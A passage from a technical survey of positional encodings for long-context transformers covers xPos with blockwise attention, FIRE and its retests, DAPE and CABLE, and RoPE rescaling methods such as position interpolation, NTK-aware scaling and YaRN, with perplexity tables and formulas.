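ALiBi subtracts from the score, so a distant token's score approaches minus infinity and its weight approaches zero. xPos multiplies the score instead. As Su Jianlin (苏剑林) pointed out soon after the preprint appeared, this has a different effect, because a score that shrinks to 0 still gives the token a weight of e⁰ = 1 before normalisation.

Thousands of such tokens can still take most of the attention away from a relevant one nearby. The decay also shrinks negative scores, so if the model would have suppressed a distant token for its content, that token's score moves up towards 0 and it gains weight. xPos therefore reduces the oscillation but not attention dilution, and Su concludes that it also needed a form of local attention.

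### Blockwise causal attention

Sun and colleagues limit the attention window with a mask they call blockwise causal attention. If the training length L is 1,024, the mask divides the text into blocks of 512 tokens. Each query can attend to the previous block and to its own block up to its own position. The first token of a block therefore attends to 513 tokens, and the last to 1,024. The distance between a query and a key never exceeds 1,023, which is the greatest distance in training. The model trains with ordinary causal attention and uses the mask only when it reads longer texts.

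No attention head can look directly at text more than two blocks back, such as a fact at the start of a long document. That text can affect the output only through successive layers. Each layer extends the reach by at most one block, so a 24-layer model could in theory reach back roughly 12,000 tokens. The real reach is probably much shorter, as Chi and colleagues found for windowed attention.

A sliding window of 1,024 tokens works slightly better than the block mask, because every token can attend to the full 1,024. On a set of books, it gave xPos a perplexity of 24.61 at 8,192 tokens, compared with 24.89 for the block mask. Sun and colleagues preferred blocks because they are faster and easier to implement. Su recommended the sliding window as a "super baseline" for any relative encoding, but a year later, in *Transformer Upgrade Path*, Su (苏剑林, 2024) wrote that many of the earlier methods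 based on local attention do not always work.

### What the mask does and what the encoding adds

Both versions of the paper test each encoding with and without the mask, using 24-layer models with L = 1,024. The preprint uses the first 4,000 or so tokens of scientific papers from arXiv. The conference version uses Project Gutenberg books from after 2019, which don't overlap with the training data. At 1,024 tokens the mask hides nothing, so the two rows for each encoding start from the same perplexity:

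| | Papers, 1,024 | Papers, 2,048 | Papers, 4,096 | Books, 1,024 | Books, 2,048 | Books, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 25.52 | 73.6 | 294.45 | 26.68 | 68.86 | 458.83 |
| RoPE with mask | 25.52 | 25.57 | 25.65 | 26.68 | 26.37 | 26.16 |
| ALiBi | 24.99 | 23.14 | 24.26 | 27.34 | 26.01 | 32.8 |
| ALiBi with mask | 24.99 | 24.6 | 25.37 | 27.34 | 27.53 | 31.82 |
| xPos | 23.31 | 22.56 | 28.43 | 26.59 | 27.29 | 63.99 |
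| xPos with mask | 23.31 | 21.6 | 20.73 | 26.59 | 25.53 | 24.89 |

RoPE also collapses without a mask in other models. In *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?*, the perplexity of a RoPE model trained on 512-token sequences rose from 23.54 at that length to 223.88 at 4,096 tokens.

The mask alone prevents this collapse. It lowers RoPE's perplexity from 294.45 to 25.65 on the papers and from 458.83 to 26.16 on the books. The decay alone also helps a great deal, but it doesn't stop perplexity from rising with length. Unmasked xPos is worse at 4,096 tokens than at the training length of 1,024, and on the books its perplexity at 8,192 is 2.4 times its perplexity at 1,024. The mask makes the sinusoidal encoding worse, raising its perplexity on the books at 8,192 tokens from about 12,700 to 28,800. Limiting the distance doesn't help a model that is unfamiliar with absolute positions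 past 1,024.

With the mask in place for both, xPos still has lower perplexity than RoPE, by 19% on the papers at 4,096 tokens and by 5% on the books at 8,192. On the papers, nearly half of that gap in perplexity points already existed at 1,024 tokens. The rest can't come from better handling of unfamiliar distances, because the mask removes them. Sun and colleagues suggest that the vectors in the higher layers drift away from those in training as information passes from block to block, and that a model that represents distance more clearly is less affected. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

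Sun and colleagues take the falling perplexity of masked xPos as a sign that it uses the extra text. But they score separate pieces, as Press and colleagues first did with ALiBi, so the early token curse applies here too. Tokens in the first block of a piece have at most 512 tokens to draw on, while all later tokens have more. The first block makes up half of a 1,024-token piece, a quarter of a 2,048-token piece and a sixteenth of an 8,192-token piece. If this were the only thing that changed, each doubling of the length would bring half the proportional gain of the one before. Projecting the improvement on the books between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens forward in this way gives a perplexity of about 24.8 at 8,192 tokens, and the measured value is 24.89. This rough calculation accounts for the whole improvement without any benefit from distant text. A sliding-window evaluation or a retrieval test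 would have been more informative, but Sun and colleagues report neither.

The paper's ablation of the decay is less favourable to the theory. Removing the rotation and keeping only the decay raised perplexity on the books to 37.11 at 1,024 tokens, so rotation is essential. But giving all pairs the same ζ of 0.286 raised perplexity by only about 1%, from 24.89 to 25.1 at 8,192 tokens. If the fastest pairs were the main source of trouble, tailoring the decay to each pair should matter more. According to Su, xPos's author privately described the gain from separate values as almost negligible.

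### The preprint and the published version

The main results make xPos look better than the ablation does. The preprint's text describes the mask as applied to all encodings at 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but the main table uses the unmasked ablation figures for RoPE and ALiBi. It therefore compares 294.45 for RoPE with 20.73 for xPos, although the figure for RoPE with the mask is 25.65. The published version makes the same uneven comparison but states that only xPos has the mask.

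xPos's advantage over RoPE at the training length also shrank between the preprint and the published version. On scientific papers at 1,024 tokens, xPos leads by 9% in the preprint. In the published version's appendix, Sun and colleagues report 17.14 against 17.24, a lead of 0.6%, and the lead on the books is 0.3%. In the same appendix, unmasked ALiBi beats masked xPos on the scientific papers at 2,048 tokens, 15.38 against 15.81, though xPos is ahead again at 4,096. For texts of normal length, xPos is at best a marginal improvement on RoPE.

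### Later tests of xPos

Xiong, Liu and colleagues at Meta (2023) tested the oscillation argument most directly, in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*. They trained versions of Llama 2 7B on a further 80 billion tokens in sequences of 32,768. They also noticed RoPE's oscillations at long range, and tried xPos to find out whether these do harm. They had already found that RoPE's tendency to weaken distant tokens kept the model from attending beyond 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, even after long training. Because xPos has the same weakness with its default settings, they raised the base of the rotations from 10,000 to 500,000 in both encodings.

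The smoother curve brought no benefit. Perplexity on books was 6.331 with xPos and 6.323 with RoPE, and on web pages and Wikipedia it was the same for both. When the model had to repeat the first sentence of its input, only RoPE with the raised base kept its performance up to 32,768 tokens. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the oscillation does not hurt language modelling. They also tested 70-billion-parameter models, trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens, on inputs twice that long. The loss stayed steady with both encodings, but the models became somewhat less accurate at repeating the first sentence, and xPos did no better than RoPE.

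These models had all begun with RoPE, which may have put xPos at a disadvantage. Converting a RoPE model to xPos can fail completely. In *Giraffe*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on 4,096-token samples with several encodings, then asked for the number belonging to one named line among many. The xPos version scored zero at every length tested. At the shortest, 2,500 tokens, a version with rescaled RoPE positions got 70% right. The xPos version's training loss also stayed higher than the others'. Pal and colleagues suspect that xPos is too different from RoPE for a model to switch by fine-tuning, or that numerical precision caused the failure, although they had calculated attention in 32-bit numbers to stop the keys from overflowing. Meta's successful conversion suggests that the switch is possible with enough training, so *Giraffe* is better evidence about how hard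 it is to convert a model than about xPos itself.

*Two Stones Hit One Bird* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this objection by comparing encodings in models trained from scratch. The models had 155 million parameters, were trained on 1,024-token sequences, and were tested on up to 8,192 tokens. On books at 8,192 tokens, ALiBi had the lowest perplexity of the existing encodings, 28.59, so it beat xPos. The paper mentions no block mask for xPos. If none was used, this result agrees with the original ablation, where ALiBi also beat unmasked xPos at 8,192 tokens. On six ordinary short benchmarks, xPos averaged 40.6 and RoPE 40.5.

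Meta kept RoPE for its long-input models, and xPos seems to have found little use in widely released language models since. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) runs experiments on 33 public base models, and none uses xPos. Sixteen use RoPE, twelve use learned absolute positions and five use ALiBi. The sample is not comprehensive and includes several old models, but it fits the pattern. Researchers have also moved to newer rotary variants. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) tests two of them, HoPE and DaRoPE, in models of up to 50 billion parameters.

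Decay with distance is still common when applied to attention weights rather than scores. *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) describes this decay as an established aid to length generalisation, with ALiBi and the more recent FoX as examples.

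## FIRE: distance as a fraction of the text read so far

*Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) proposed FIRE, which divides the distance between two tokens by the length of the text read so far. A small learned network then turns this fraction into a bias on the attention score. ALiBi, by contrast, penalises distant tokens by a fixed rule, and xPos relies on a mask that hides them. FIRE's fraction lies between 0 and 1 in a text of any length, so the network never receives a number outside the range it trained on. In Li and colleagues' tests, perplexity stayed flat up to four times the training length L, but two other groups later trained FIRE models and saw perplexity explode at that length.

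### Dividing by the query's position

For a query at place i and a key at place j, the simplest version adds this bias to the score:

$$b(i,j) = f\!\left(\frac{i-j}{i}\right)$$

The network f has two hidden layers of 32 units and is trained together with the rest of the model. It takes a single number and returns one bias for each attention head. The causal mask keeps the distance i − j smaller than i, so the input stays between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues call the method progressive interpolation because, as a text grows, its tokens divide this range into smaller steps.

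A key 1,000 tokens back from position 2,000 gives 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. A key 4,000 tokens back from position 8,000 also gives 0.5, so it gets the same bias. If the training length L is 2,000, the model never saw a distance of 4,000 in training, but it did see the fraction 0.5.

Using the fraction alone makes the order of nearby tokens harder to distinguish as the text grows, and word order matters most among nearby tokens. The previous token's fraction is 0.0005 at position 2,000 but 0.000125 at position 8,000, where the token four places back has the fraction 0.0005. If f falls steeply enough near zero to give the previous token 1 point more than the one before it at position 2,000, the same curve gives it only a quarter of a point more at position 8,000.

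### The logarithm and the threshold

Li and colleagues therefore take logarithms before dividing, and stop dividing by i in short texts:

$$b(i,j) = f\!\left(\frac{\ln(c\,(i-j)+1)}{\ln(c\,\max(\tau,i)+1)}\right)$$

The model learns both c and the threshold τ. With c = 0.1, its starting value in the published code, the inputs to f are:

| Distance | Fraction, position 2,000 | Fraction, position 8,000 | With logarithm, position 2,000 | With logarithm, position 8,000 |
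|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.000125 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.870 | 0.690 |
| 4,000 | – | 0.5 | – | 0.897 |

The previous token's input now falls by about a fifth instead of three quarters. In exchange, the inputs for the two halfway points no longer match exactly. They are 0.870 at position 2,000 and 0.897 at position 8,000.

Up to position τ the denominator is constant, so the bias depends on distance alone, as in ALiBi or T5. Beyond τ it also depends on the query's position, so FIRE is not strictly a relative encoding there. In the 125-million-parameter model trained on 2,048 tokens, τ ended up between 1,200 and 1,600, depending on the layer, so training exposed the model to only a little rescaling of distances. With c = 0.1 and τ = 1,400, the denominator grows by 8% from τ to the end of a training text, and by another 26% from there to position 8,192.

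### Copying the older biases

Li and colleagues prove that FIRE can reproduce the biases of T5, ALiBi, KERPLE and Sandwich. For any length L₀ there is a transformation in place of the logarithm, a threshold and a network f with which FIRE gives exactly the same bias as the older scheme for every pair of tokens up to position L₀. The proof sets τ = L₀, which makes the denominator constant. For an ALiBi head with slope m, it leaves out the logarithm and chooses $f(x) = -mL_0x$:

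$$b(i,j) = -mL_0 \cdot \frac{i-j}{L_0} = -m(i-j)$$

For T5, f becomes a step function with one step per bucket. These constructions use step functions, powers and cosines inside the network, while the trained models use ordinary ReLU units, which could only approximate some of these functions.

The theorem shows that FIRE is flexible, but not whether it extrapolates, because the theorem holds only where the fraction is switched off. Past L₀, the copy of ALiBi has slope $mL_0/i$, which shrinks as the text grows. With m = 1/256 and L₀ = 2,048, the slope at position 8,192 is 1/1,024, so the furthest token loses at most 8 points, compared with 32 under ALiBi. The copy reaches four times as far back as ALiBi but spreads its attention over four times as many tokens.

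### What a bounded input guarantees

Because its inputs are bounded, f doesn't have to extrapolate, and the bias stays bounded too. However, the number of tokens that share a given bias can still grow with position. With the bare fraction, 200 tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.6 at position 2,000, and 800 do at position 8,000. A head that gives most weight to this range then has to average over four times as many tokens. The logarithm slows this growth for heads that attend to nearby tokens. With c = 0.1, a head that attends only to inputs below 0.5 covers 133 tokens at position 2,048 and 276 at position 8,192.

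Eventually attention dilution must set in. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* derives a limit that applies here. If all scores, including the bias, lie between −λ and λ, then K nearby tokens among M others can receive at most this share of the attention:

$$\frac{K e^{2\lambda}}{K e^{2\lambda} + M}$$

With λ = 3, the nearest 100 tokens can receive up to 84% of the attention in a text of 8,000 tokens, but at most 4% in a text of a million.

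Lian (2026), in *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention*, concludes that only a positional term that falls without bound can prevent dilution. ALiBi has such a term, but it leaves distant text with almost no attention. FIRE's bias cannot fall without bound, so the model can still attend to distant tokens, but the bias cannot protect nearby ones from dilution indefinitely. In experiments with other additive biases, Lian changed the bias in trained models only at distances greater than L and found that its shape there directly affected predictions. When the bias stopped falling beyond L, the loss at the longest test length rose by 0.039 on average. When a slowly falling bias fell faster beyond L, the loss dropped by 0.200.

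### Perplexity up to 8,192 tokens

Li and colleagues trained models with 125 million and 350 million parameters on 2,048-token sequences of web text, about 315 billion tokens in all. The results for the smaller model include NoPE, a Transformer with no explicit position encoding. The figures are natural logarithms of perplexity:

| | 512 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 3.149 | 3.054 | 3.046 | 3.056 |
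| FIRE without threshold | 3.161 | 3.062 | 3.057 | 3.085 |
| FIRE without threshold or logarithm | 3.194 | 3.099 | 3.216 | 3.334 |
| KERPLE | 3.326 | 3.170 | 3.156 | 3.158 |
| T5 bias | 3.164 | 3.064 | 3.095 | 3.181 |
| NoPE | 3.206 | 3.111 | 3.287 | 3.410 |
| RoPE | 3.178 | 3.070 | 3.375 | 3.519 |
| ALiBi | 3.320 | 3.216 | 3.438 | 3.537 |

At 8,192 tokens, FIRE's ordinary perplexity was 21.24, compared with 23.52 for KERPLE, the best of the older schemes. FIRE also led at shorter lengths, and the 350-million-parameter models showed the same trends on web text, scientific papers and computer code.

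But FIRE's log perplexity was 3.05 at 2,048 tokens and 3.06 at 8,192, so it gained nothing from the added text. Li and colleagues scored each input in a single pass without a sliding window, so the early token curse alone should have given longer inputs a small advantage. That advantage is about 0.02 by the rough calculation used above for xPos, which would have lowered FIRE's log perplexity to 3.03 on comparable text. Tokens with more than 2,048 others before them were therefore probably a little harder for the model to predict.

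The version with neither logarithm nor threshold is the clearest evidence that a bounded input is not enough. Its inputs also stay between 0 and 1, yet its perplexity rose by 26% between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. Another variant kept the logarithm and threshold but replaced the network with a linear function, which makes it almost the same as KERPLE, except that its bias weakens as the text grows. Its log perplexity rose from 3.11 to 3.32, while KERPLE's hardly changed. Rescaling was meant to prevent this kind of increase, but in this variant it probably caused it.

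### Two retests

Later groups used FIRE as a baseline for their own encodings. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *DAPE*, trained 125-million-parameter models on scientific papers, averaged three runs, and scored only the last 256 tokens of each input, which removes the early token curse. Veisi, Amirzadeh and Mansourian (2025), in *Context-aware Biases for Length Extrapolation*, trained 334-million-parameter models on educational web pages. FIRE's perplexities at multiples of the training length were:

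| | L | At L | At 2L | At 4L | At 8L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2,048 | 21.20 | 21.03 | 21.24 | not tested |
| Zheng and colleagues | 512 | 4.57 | 4.70 | 30.1 | 165.5 |
| Veisi and colleagues | 1,024 | 17.11 | 19.60 | 102.0 | 383.1 |

ALiBi, by contrast, stayed between 4.5 and 5.1 in Zheng and colleagues' test and between 16.5 and 17.5 in Veisi and colleagues'. Veisi and colleagues observe that FIRE can give distant tokens more attention than ALiBi or KERPLE can, but that this did not help in their setting.

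The three groups' results conflict, and nobody has tested why. Li and colleagues trained on 30 to 50 times as many tokens as the other groups, which may have allowed f to learn a smoother curve. Yet a 44-million-parameter model that Veisi and colleagues trained on less than 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia deteriorated more slowly, from 22.90 at 1,024 tokens to 54.89 at 8,192. The threshold may also contribute. It starts at 512 in the published code, and if it stays there in a model with L = 512, training never rescales a distance. But Li and colleagues also trained with L = 512 and report that FIRE was still the best scheme overall. FIRE's stability evidently depends on training details that the formula does not specify.

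### SCROLLS: every model fine-tuned on 8,192 tokens

SCROLLS is a collection of seven tasks on long documents, including questions about research papers and stories, summaries of meetings and television scripts, and judgements about contracts. Li and colleagues took the models trained on 2,048 tokens and fine-tuned each of them on every task with inputs of 8,192 tokens. The test therefore measures how well a pretrained model adapts to longer inputs, not zero-shot extension. It includes RoPE with position interpolation, which compresses positions into the trained range. The columns without the contract task are recalculated from the individual scores:

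| | 125M, all tasks | 125M, without contracts | 350M, all tasks | 350M, without contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 25.64 | 16.1 | 27.05 | 17.4 |
| T5 bias | 24.14 | 15.7 | 25.27 | 16.9 |
| KERPLE | 24.11 | 15.5 | 25.72 | 17.1 |
| RoPE, interpolated | 23.23 | 15.1 | 26.04 | 16.3 |
| NoPE | 22.56 | 14.2 | 24.34 | 16.0 |
| RoPE | 20.38 | 11.8 | 22.39 | 12.8 |
| ALiBi | 15.06 | 6.4 | 16.58 | 7.9 |

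FIRE has the best average at both sizes, but much of its lead comes from the contract task, whose median document has 2,148 tokens, barely more than the training length. On the other six tasks, the smaller FIRE model leads the T5 bias by 0.4 points, and the larger one leads KERPLE by 0.2. The contract scores are also erratic. A version of FIRE that shares one bias network among all layers scored 75.2 on contracts, compared with 82.9 for the original, but did slightly better on the other tasks.

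The gap between ALiBi and all the other schemes is much larger. Even NoPE, which gives the model no distance signal, scored 7.5 points higher than ALiBi. KERPLE predicted 512-token texts about as badly as ALiBi did but still scored 24.11 on SCROLLS, so poor general quality does not explain the gap.

The most likely cause is that fine-tuning changed the model's weights but not ALiBi's slopes, so the penalty on distant tokens stayed as steep as before. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to new distances, as it evidently did for interpolated RoPE, but a fixed penalty is harder to overcome through training. An encoding that lets the model attend to distant tokens is a better starting point for later training on long texts than one that stays stable by suppressing those tokens.

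### NarrativeQA up to 32,768 tokens

Li and colleagues then tested the smaller models that they had fine-tuned on NarrativeQA, the SCROLLS task with questions about books and film scripts. Its median document has almost 58,000 tokens, so the 8,192 tokens used in fine-tuning hold only about a seventh of a typical one. The models received between 512 and 32,768 tokens with no further training. Scores measure the overlap in words with the correct answer, out of 100:

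| | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 6.2 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| KERPLE | 5.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| T5 bias | 4.6 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| RoPE, interpolated for 8,192 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| RoPE, interpolated for 32,768 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| NoPE | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| ALiBi | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

FIRE improved as the input grew to 8,192 tokens, the length used in fine-tuning, but improved little beyond that. Its best score was 9.9 at 24,576 tokens, only slightly above the 9.6 at 8,192, even with three times as much of the story. This agrees with the perplexity results, which also suggest that FIRE can handle text longer than any it trained on but hardly uses the extra text. ALiBi's score was almost the same with 512 tokens as with 8,192, as you would expect if the model still used only the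 nearest text after fine-tuning. All the scores are very low, so small differences between schemes mean little.

### Adding 100-digit numbers

FIRE's strongest extrapolation result is in arithmetic. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained 25-million-parameter models to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. The best of ten FIRE models added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy. The best models with RoPE, KERPLE or NoPE became visibly less accurate beyond 60 digits.

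FIRE was one of four ingredients in the models. Another was randomised positions, a technique from *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023). Instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, four tokens might get the positions 3, 17, 40 and 52, drawn in increasing order from a range longer than any test input. This teaches the model to handle large positions while it trains on short texts. FIRE's small network takes these random positions as input, as *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) explains. The random positions made FIRE much better at long sums and KERPLE much worse.

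The other two ingredients changed how the sums were written. Zhou and colleagues reversed the digits, so that the model computes the last digit first and can carry as people do on paper. They also added hints by marking matching digits with the same letter, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. Without these hints, every encoding failed beyond the trained lengths, and FIRE did poorly even on 40-digit sums. The hints let the model rely largely on matching letters instead of tracking positions. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, FIRE with randomised positions but no hints reached only 55.7% on binary addition, where guessing gives 50%. Their test was also harder, because the models trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and had to handle up to 500.

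Success also varied greatly between training runs. The ten FIRE models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and added numbers of up to 40 digits perfectly, yet two scored close to zero on 100-digit sums. Performance on trained lengths therefore did not predict which models would extrapolate. In a further 15 runs, the order of the training examples also made a large difference. More parameters did not help either, as a model with 5 million reached 80% at 100 digits and beat one with 268 million.

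Models extrapolated further when trained on longer examples. Those trained on up to 10 digits did not extrapolate, those trained on up to 20 reached about 25, those trained on up to 30 reached about 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. Zhou and colleagues conclude that nothing in the Transformer's design rules out length generalisation. Their experiments support this for addition with hints, but the method's success depends on the random seed, which makes it a weak basis for training a large model only on short texts.

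### Biases that depend on the text

FIRE learns its bias from data, but once training ends, the bias depends only on position. Zheng and colleagues object that such a bias is at best right on average over all training texts. If "Hakuna" and "Matata" always occur together in a long text, the model should link them at any distance. Their method, DAPE, therefore gives a second small network g both the content score s and the bias b:

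$$s_{ij}' = s_{ij} + b_{ij} + g(s_{ij},\, b_{ij})$$

The network processes all heads of a layer together, so a strong match in one head can change the bias in another. Zheng and colleagues call DAPE the first encoding to adapt to the text's meaning, but the follow-up paper *DAPE V2* (2024) traces the idea to an older model, Transformer-XL.

DAPE reduced FIRE's perplexity on scientific papers at 8,192 tokens from 308.6 to 6.16, still higher than the 4.49 at the training length of 512. DAPE worked better with KERPLE, where perplexity fell from 4.51 at 512 tokens to 4.05 at 2,048 and 3.86 at 8,192. But Zheng and colleagues do not say whether the same 256 tokens were scored at every length, so some of the drop may come from easier text.

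An ablation on books helps to separate the effect of content from that of the extra network. With KERPLE alone, perplexity rose from 19.68 at 512 tokens to 39.31 at 8,192. Adding a network that saw only the bias reduced perplexity at 8,192 tokens to 23.49, and one that also saw the content score reduced it to 17.88. Most of the improvement came without any information about content, but only the full version did better at 8,192 tokens than at 512, where its perplexity was 19.22. This gives the objection to fixed biases some support, although the evidence is still perplexity and not retrieval.

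Veisi and colleagues' own method, CABLE, makes distance depend on the text. Each token adds a learned amount, possibly zero, to a running total. The penalty between two tokens is the growth of that total from one to the other, multiplied by a weight that depends on the query. If every token adds 1 and the weight is fixed, the result is ALiBi. The CABLE model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens improved from a perplexity of 16.52 at that length to 15.41 at 15,360 tokens.

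Lian retested CABLE in 2026 against RoPE with YaRN, a method of rescaling rotary positions. The models had 100 million parameters and trained on sequences of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. CABLE had the lower loss beyond the training length in every run, by 0.059 to 0.074 on average. Part of that lead already existed at the training length, and the rest shrank from 0.040 to 0.029 as the training length grew.

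Lian also measured where attention went in smaller models trained on 512 tokens. CABLE gave only about 5% of its attention to tokens more than 512 places back, so its stability, like ALiBi's, comes largely from making little use of distant text.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contextualized Equivariant Positional Encoding*, go further with TAPE, which updates the position vectors at every layer according to the text. They report gains in arithmetic and passkey retrieval, and can add TAPE to an existing model by fine-tuning.

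Schröder and colleagues know of no use of additive biases such as KERPLE and FIRE outside research so far, and suggest that the extra computation may be one reason.

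## Rescaling rotary positions without further training

Developers who want to use ALiBi, xPos or FIRE have to choose it before they train a model. Other methods take a model that already uses RoPE and change only its rotation angles, not its weights. The best of these changes keep perplexity steady on texts many times longer than the training length L. It is less clear whether the model can then find facts in the added text. Models failed to do so in a 2025 test but often succeeded in a 2026 test.

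### Angles that training never reached

RoPE's slow pairs cause the trouble past L. In a head with 128 entries and base 10,000, the slowest of the 64 pairs needs about 54,400 tokens for one full turn. If L is 4,096, this pair turns by at most 27 degrees during training. Across an input of 16,384 tokens it turns by up to 108 degrees, and training did not determine what score the model should give at angles past 27 degrees. Eighteen of the 64 pairs do not complete a turn within 4,096 tokens. The other 46 complete at least one, so greater distances produce no new angles for any of these pairs individually.

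Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, looked at how much damage the new angles can do. For a fixed query and key, the score at distance t is a sum of waves:

$$a(t) = \text{Re} \sum_{r=0}^{d/2-1} h_r\, e^{i t \theta_r}$$

The coefficients $h_r$ depend on the contents of the two vectors. With 64 of them, the sum can fit almost any curve. Chen and colleagues fitted it to random points between −1 and 1 at distances up to 2,048. The fitted curve stayed close to that range up to distance 2,048 but rose above 8,000 beyond it. A trained model need not have such extreme coefficients, and a fit that penalised large ones did not show this growth. But LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model with L = 2,048, did fail beyond its training length. Its perplexity on books rose from 7.20 at 2,048 tokens to more than 1,000 at 4,096.

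The damage also affects attention between nearby tokens. Chen and colleagues report that a model with L = 2,048 can't answer a question at position 3,000 even if the evidence is at position 2,900. Training covered distances of 100, but a few very large attention scores at long range leave little weight for the evidence.

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that doesn't require enormous scores. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B, a head's queries cluster in one direction and its keys in another, so a typical query and key have a slightly negative dot product. The first token's key is unusually short, so its product with any query is near zero, which is higher than the typical product. The first token therefore becomes the attention sink, which receives the head's attention weight when the head has nothing to retrieve. Rotation spreads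 both clusters around the origin, and on long inputs they overlap, so ordinary tokens start to outscore the sink by chance. The average product of queries and keys began to rise only after each model's training length, about 2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for the other two. This timing fits the explanation well but doesn't rule out other causes that begin at the same length.

### Position interpolation

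The simplest remedy is to squeeze the long text into the trained range. If L′ is the new length and S = L′/L the scale factor, position interpolation replaces each position m by m/S, which slows every pair equally:

$$\theta_r' = \frac{\theta_r}{S}$$

With L = 4,096 and S = 4, the last token of a 16,384-token input gets a position just below 4,096, so the slowest pair stays within the 27 degrees it covered in training. But the fastest pair, which turned by about 57 degrees per token in training, now turns by only 14. Since every score now depends on a quarter of the true distance, a head that used to attend most to the previous token will, for the same contents, attend most to the token four places back. The three tokens in between are at distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which never occurred in training.

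Chen and colleagues prove that these in-between values are safe in one sense. The score at a fractional distance can differ from a straight line between its two whole-number neighbours by at most

$$\frac{d\,\max_r |h_r|}{32 \ln 10000} \approx \frac{d\,\max_r |h_r|}{295}$$

They compare this with an older upper limit on RoPE's scores at any distance, which is at least 600 times larger. However, the older limit applies to the score itself, while the new one applies to how far the score departs from a line. The theorem explains why interpolated scores don't explode, but it doesn't guarantee that a model can read texts whose neighbouring tokens have positions so close together.

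Interpolation without further training only partly allowed LLaMA 7B to read past its training length. Its perplexity on books was 16.1 at 8,192 tokens and 112 at 16,384, compared with the original model's 7.20 at 2,048. Chen and colleagues meant interpolation as a starting point for fine-tuning, and a short run brought perplexity below 7.

### NTK-aware scaling and YaRN

Only the slow pairs reach unfamiliar angles, so there is no need to slow the fast ones. NTK-aware scaling, which a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed in June 2023, raises RoPE's base instead of dividing the positions. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory that helps explain why networks have difficulty learning fine detail from slowly varying inputs. The new base and the resulting speeds are

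$$b' = b\,S^{d/(d-2)}, \qquad \theta_r' = \theta_r\, S^{-2r/(d-2)}$$

The fastest pair keeps its speed, and the slowest pair's speed is divided by exactly S. For S = 4 and d = 128, the base goes from 10,000 to about 40,900. But some pairs in between slow down too little. Pair 55, for example, reaches 86 degrees in training at L = 4,096, but 102 degrees at 16,384 even with the new base. Users therefore have to set S higher than the extension they want, and can find a good value only by trial.

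Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, sort the pairs by how many turns they complete within L. Call this number $n_r = L\theta_r/2\pi$. Then

$$\theta_r' = (1-\gamma_r)\frac{\theta_r}{S} + \gamma_r\theta_r, \qquad \gamma_r = \begin{cases} 0 & n_r < 1 \\ (n_r-1)/31 & 1 \le n_r \le 32 \\ 1 & n_r > 32 \end{cases}$$

Pairs that never complete a turn get full interpolation, pairs with more than 32 turns stay as they were, and the rest get a mixture. Peng and colleagues found the limits of 1 and 32 by experiment on Llama models. For L = 4,096, d = 128 and S = 4, the three methods multiply the speeds of some typical pairs by these factors:

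| Pair | Turns within 4,096 tokens | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 652 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 37 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 32 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 55 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 63 (slowest) | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

YaRN also multiplies every attention score by $(1 + 0.1\ln S)^2$, which is 1.30 for S = 4 and 1.63 for S = 16. This makes the softmax more selective, which counteracts attention dilution. Peng and colleagues got the formula by searching for the multiplier that gave the lowest perplexity on LLaMA models of four sizes, without fine-tuning them. Without the multiplier, YaRN is the same as an earlier method called NTK-by-parts, which changes only the rotation speeds.

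All these methods can run with a fixed S or with dynamic scaling, which sets S to the current length divided by L and never below 1. A fixed S changes the angles even in short texts. With S = 16, LLaMA 7B's perplexity on mathematical papers and proofs at 2,048 tokens rose from 4.05 to 4.61 under YaRN, and to more than 100 under position interpolation. Dynamic scaling leaves the model untouched up to L. With S matched to the length in this way and no fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues measured these perplexities:

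| | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 4.05 | 3.90 | 6.18 | over 10 | over 100 |
| NTK-aware | 4.05 | 5.97 | over 10 | over 10 | over 10 |
| NTK-by-parts | 4.05 | 3.71 | 4.11 | 5.79 | over 10 |
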